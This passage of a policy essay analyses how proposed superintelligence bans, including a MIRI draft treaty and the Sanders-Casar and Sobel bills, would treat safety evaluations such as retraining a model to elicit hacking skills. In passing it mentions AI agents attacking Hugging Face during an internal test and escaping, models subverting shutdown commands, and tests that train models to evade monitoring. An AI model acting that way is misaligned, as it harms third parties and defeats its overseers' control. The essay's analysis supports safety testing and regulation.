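Based on figures from Scher and colleagues, 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do this in about ten and a half hours. Training the model on its own attempts instead of worked solutions would take more computing, because the model would have to generate those attempts.

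The model's original training took far more compute than the test. If the developer used 20 trillion tokens, the same formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20,000 times as much. The test is therefore tiny if a law counts only the new training, but the institute is working on a very large system if the law counts all the training behind the model.

### MIRI's limits on training

The MIRI draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. A new technical body would run the agreement day to day, and either government could veto its decisions. The draft sets three limits on the computing used in a training run.

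| Limit | What happens above it | Compared with the institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, any training | The run needs approval, and the technical body may monitor it | About 17 times as large |
| 10²³ FLOP, further training of an existing model | Ban | About 170 times as large |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, any training | Ban | About 1,700 times as large |

The draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. The institute could therefore run its test without telling anyone. It could also run the test in its own building, because only groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities.

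Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. They set the top limit slightly below the compute developers had used to train some of the best models of 2025. The larger version of gpt-oss, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could train another model on that scale under the agreement, but researchers could keep studying gpt-oss and retrain it within the 10²³ FLOP limit.

Larger elicitation projects would be much harder. Above 10²² FLOP, the institute would have to show officials all its training code and data, use only training techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A team studying biological weapons might not want foreign inspectors to read its exercises, even though the draft has rules against copying them. The technical body could also pause a run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".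 Testers are trying to produce these, so an official who applied the clause literally could pause a test because it was working.

A team might also reach 10²² FLOP sooner than it expected. Testers often retrain a model many times to find the best settings, and the draft's definition of a training run includes large searches of this kind. If the institute tried 17 versions of its test and officials counted them as one search, the total would be just over the limit.

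### No defence of good intentions

Under the draft, officials must presume that AI development which breaks the limits without authorisation has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The presumption has no exception for someone who can show that an oversized run was a safety test, so a tester has to establish that purpose by getting permission in advance. The chemist in *Copeland*, by contrast, could still try to prove at his trial that his purpose was lawful.

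The agreement would bind governments, which would then set penalties for their own researchers. A government that allowed an unauthorised run could face sanctions and, as a last resort, a cyber or military attack on the computers involved.

This is harsh, but inspectors can count operations much more easily than they can judge motives, and the drafters believe that a single mistake could be fatal. An honest team is also unlikely to break the ban by accident, since the institute's test would have to be about 170 times as large to break it.

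### Research limited by subject

Limits on computing would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP, which would not need approval, would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does today. A single invention can also reduce the computing needed suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

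Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, including:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing it needs;
- ways of training a model across many sites to avoid monitoring;
- better ways of making AI chips;
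- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would classify restricted research as "controlled" or "banned". Controlled research could continue if the researchers' government monitored it and made it available for review. Nobody could carry out banned research, and governments could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

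The institute's test would probably be legal under Article VIII because it uses a known method to make a model better at one task and doesn't make training more efficient in general. But these restrictions apply to projects of any size, so even a small project on a restricted subject could be illegal. If the institute invented a better way to draw out hidden abilities that worked for every kind of task, officials could reasonably say it had improved the training of general-purpose AI.

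Testing whether a model can do AI research would be riskier still. To find the model's limits, the institute might train it on AI research problems. Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body should look for this kind of training data, because a model that can automate AI research could speed up progress towards superintelligence. That ability is among the most important to measure, so the draft should specify who may test for it.

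Testers who only write prompts would have more freedom. The training limits don't apply to prompting because it doesn't change a model's parameters, and the draft excludes prompting from its definition of methods for creating frontier models. The drafters still want the technical body to follow progress in prompting, since a new technique could make an old model much more capable.

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that kept in touch with people working near the restricted subjects and punished those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations whose projects were hard to distinguish from restricted research. Teams that test for dangerous abilities would be obvious candidates for this oversight. The drafters think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies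 employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. This could help a safety team that came across a more efficient training method while testing something else. But Article IX doesn't guarantee immunity to teams that report their discoveries, so some would probably keep quiet.

### Exceptions for evaluations and alignment

Article IV of the draft lets the technical body authorise "carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations", but does not exempt this work automatically. A carveout could allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption that officials will approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also mentions specialised training for narrow safety purposes. The head of the technical body would have to consider the activity safe, and either the United States or China could veto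 the exception.

The exception is in the article on training limits, and it does not clearly lift Article VIII's restrictions on research topics. A team that wanted to test a new elicitation method with a very large training run might need one decision about the size of the run and another about the research.

Article XIII lets the technical body test models that developers have trained within the limits, and use the results to decide whether the limits should change. The body's own officials would do the testing, so this article gives universities and charities no role. Governments might get only a summary of the results, although the head of the body could release details if this seemed necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

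Article VIII has no general exception for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Most of this research wouldn't need one, because studying how an existing model works doesn't usually make models more capable. Some alignment research does, though. For example, a method that makes a model follow complicated instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful for AI research.

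*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explicitly lets governments make voluntary contributions to research on alignment and on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). The later draft's budget clause omits this provision, which would be worth restoring because the drafters suggest keeping the restrictions until alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years.

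### Who decides what counts as banned research?

One reader welcomed the attempt to ban research into general AI, but summed up Article VIII as creating a committee to define that research and then banning it. The reader worried that a committee under pressure to relax the rules could easily choose a definition that looked sensible but failed to stop dangerous work. One of the drafters replied that they did not yet have good answers on the article's details, and might spend a couple of months working on them.

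The reader also offered some ideas, while calling them bad ones. One was to require researchers to name a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, rather than something as broad as predicting text. This would be fairly easy to check, like the purpose of a project under an embryo research licence. A second was to ban any system that would work well if other people copied it into a different field. But someone would have to test this, and a successful test might itself be banned research. A third was to ban any system that testers could use to do certain listed things. Whether a system was legal would then depend on the results of elicitation, so the law would need to authorise people to carry it out.

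Some official discretion is probably unavoidable, because nobody can list training methods that don't exist yet. American officials have had similar trouble with gain-of-function research, which they have redefined repeatedly since 2014. The MIRI draft requires the technical body to answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies, so a careful team could ask before starting. But Article VIII sets no deadline for an answer and gives researchers no right of appeal.

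The head of the technical body could also change the boundary immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk, so a legal project could become restricted overnight. When the government adds a drug to Schedule I, the HALT Fentanyl Act lets registered scientists already studying it continue if they apply within 90 days. A similar rule would be too generous for a dangerous training method, but it would suit a team only studying an existing model.

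### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A person who broke or tried to evade these rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty".

The sponsors' description of the banned systems changed during September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar that predates the bill's introduction, includes any system that could match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the introduced bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds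 human performance across most domains. Both documents also include AI that could disempower humanity.

The newer wording is better for testers because exceeding people at most tasks is a much higher threshold than matching them at many. The older wording about easy modification could also have caused trouble. Elicitation often shows what a model can do after a small modification, so a successful test might have shown that the developer's system was already banned.

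Neither the summary nor the press release mentions a research exemption, though short descriptions can leave out exceptions. The new department would monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of abilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. These duties imply that somebody would have to test models. Checking that an ability is gone, for example, requires trying to make the model use it. Neither document specifies whether the department, the developer or an outside body would do the testing.

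The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said in an earlier announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that the ban would cover systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands", but the one-page summary lists subverting shutdown among the abilities whose removal the agency would supervise. This leaves it unclear whether the ability alone would make a model illegal. If it would, a developer might avoid looking for it. A developer would have much less to fear from a test that led to a supervised repair.

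The pause would be more likely than the permanent ban to block the institute's test. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the model in the example took 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the pause would cover it even though the test adds almost nothing to that total. The institute's lawyers would then have to decide whether retraining a copy counted as developing advanced AI. It might, since the purpose is to make the copy better at hacking. If the developer had trained the model on 10 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, it would be below the threshold and the same test could go ahead.

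Prompting the model without retraining it would be legally safer, because that doesn't develop anything in the ordinary sense. But it may miss abilities that a criminal could bring out with ten hours of training. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding supervised evaluations from the pause, much as the FRONTIER Act excludes them from its definition of deployment.

Landes reports that the Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

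### Sobel's bill and the "precursors" to superintelligence

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities.

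This definition depends on control rather than general intelligence, so a system that was poor at most subjects but very good at evading the police and the armed forces could qualify. The word "operation" also matters to testers, because they have to run a model to test it. If a test showed that a model met the definition, the testers could break the ban by running it again to confirm the result. A sensible exemption would let them secure the model, repeat the necessary tests under supervision and report their findings.

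The bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", which Mondaq describes as resources or inputs that someone could use to develop superintelligence. This is meant to stop them from contributing materially to its development. By that description, precursors could include chips, training methods and perhaps existing models. The institute's model might well be one, so the institute might have to register it or restrict access.

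The hacking test would probably not contribute materially to superintelligence, because it uses a known method on a narrow task. The answer is less clear if the institute trains a model to evade monitoring or resist shutdown, because it would then be developing, on a small scale, the ability that defines the banned system. Such a test can be valuable because it shows whether a developer's controls would work against a model trying to defeat them. Ministers could protect it by exempting approved evaluations from the precursor rules, but they would need to approve outside testers as well as the government's own AI Security Institute.

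The bill is unlikely to become law soon, because bills from individual MPs rarely pass without the government's help. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

### A bill that restricts only deployment

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) leaves developers much freer to do research. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused could not deploy its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it deployed the model anyway.

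The bill defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, so its ban doesn't cover internal testing. A developer could retrain a model to hack, run it on its own computers and study the results without breaking the ban. Giving a copy to an outside institute might count as deployment, but this would be legal if the developer was taking part in the government's programme. The institute's model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the bill wouldn't cover it anyway.

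This approach avoids having to define safety research, but it does little about danger inside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had deployed them in that sense. Government testers might have noticed beforehand that the agents were likely to escape, but the deployment ban would not have stopped OpenAI from running the test.

### What should a computing limit count?

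A limit on each new run, as in the MIRI draft, works as a definitional exclusion for small experiments. The institute doesn't have to persuade anyone that its research is worthwhile, just as a chemist making less than 100 grams of explosive needs no manufacturing licence. But a criminal with a downloadable model could use the same ten hours of training to make a hacking tool. Other laws would have to stop this, since the MIRI limits are designed to prevent superintelligence, not this kind of misuse.

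A limit on the total training behind a system, as in the two American bills, can cover a small change to a powerful model. This is useful because even a small change may matter a lot. But the limit also brings safety tests under the law, so the law needs a separate exemption for them unless, like S. 2938, it restricts only deployment.

Lawmakers could combine the two methods by letting approved institutes retrain even very large models for tests below 10²² FLOP, as long as the institutes kept the retrained copies on secure computers and deleted them afterwards. An inspector could estimate the computing used from the number of parameters and tokens, then compare it with records of chip use. The inspector would still need to look at the training data, because the amount of computing doesn't show whether the institute taught the model to hack or to translate French.

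### Would a ban stop the research that could end it?

Some supporters of a ban work at AI companies. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

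Scher and colleagues argue that governments should impose a ban early, partly because it can then be narrower. If nobody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments can focus on restricting training and let people use existing models fairly freely. Once such a model exists, they also have to control what people do with it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. This argument gives researchers who want to keep working with today's models a reason to support a ban on stronger ones.

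The drafters accept that their plan has serious drawbacks. It would delay useful technology, give up the American lead in AI and risk leaking secrets through inspections. Governments could also misuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers, although the drafters think a race to superintelligence would create a greater risk of tyranny. They say restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary to make the computing limits work. President Trump's administration, which sees AI as a contest with China, has resisted much milder rules.

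The most important disagreement for safety researchers is over whether they can solve alignment without building more capable models. Some AI companies hope such models will do much of the research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first ones may be unable to solve the hardest problems or may be misaligned themselves, and that building better ones would add to the danger.

They also believe that far harder alignment problems will probably appear only in very capable systems, where people might not survive a failure. This is a strong reason not to build such systems casually, but it also means that a long record of success with weaker models might not show that a stronger one would be safe. Governments would then have to decide whether to lift the ban without having seen the problems that worried them most.
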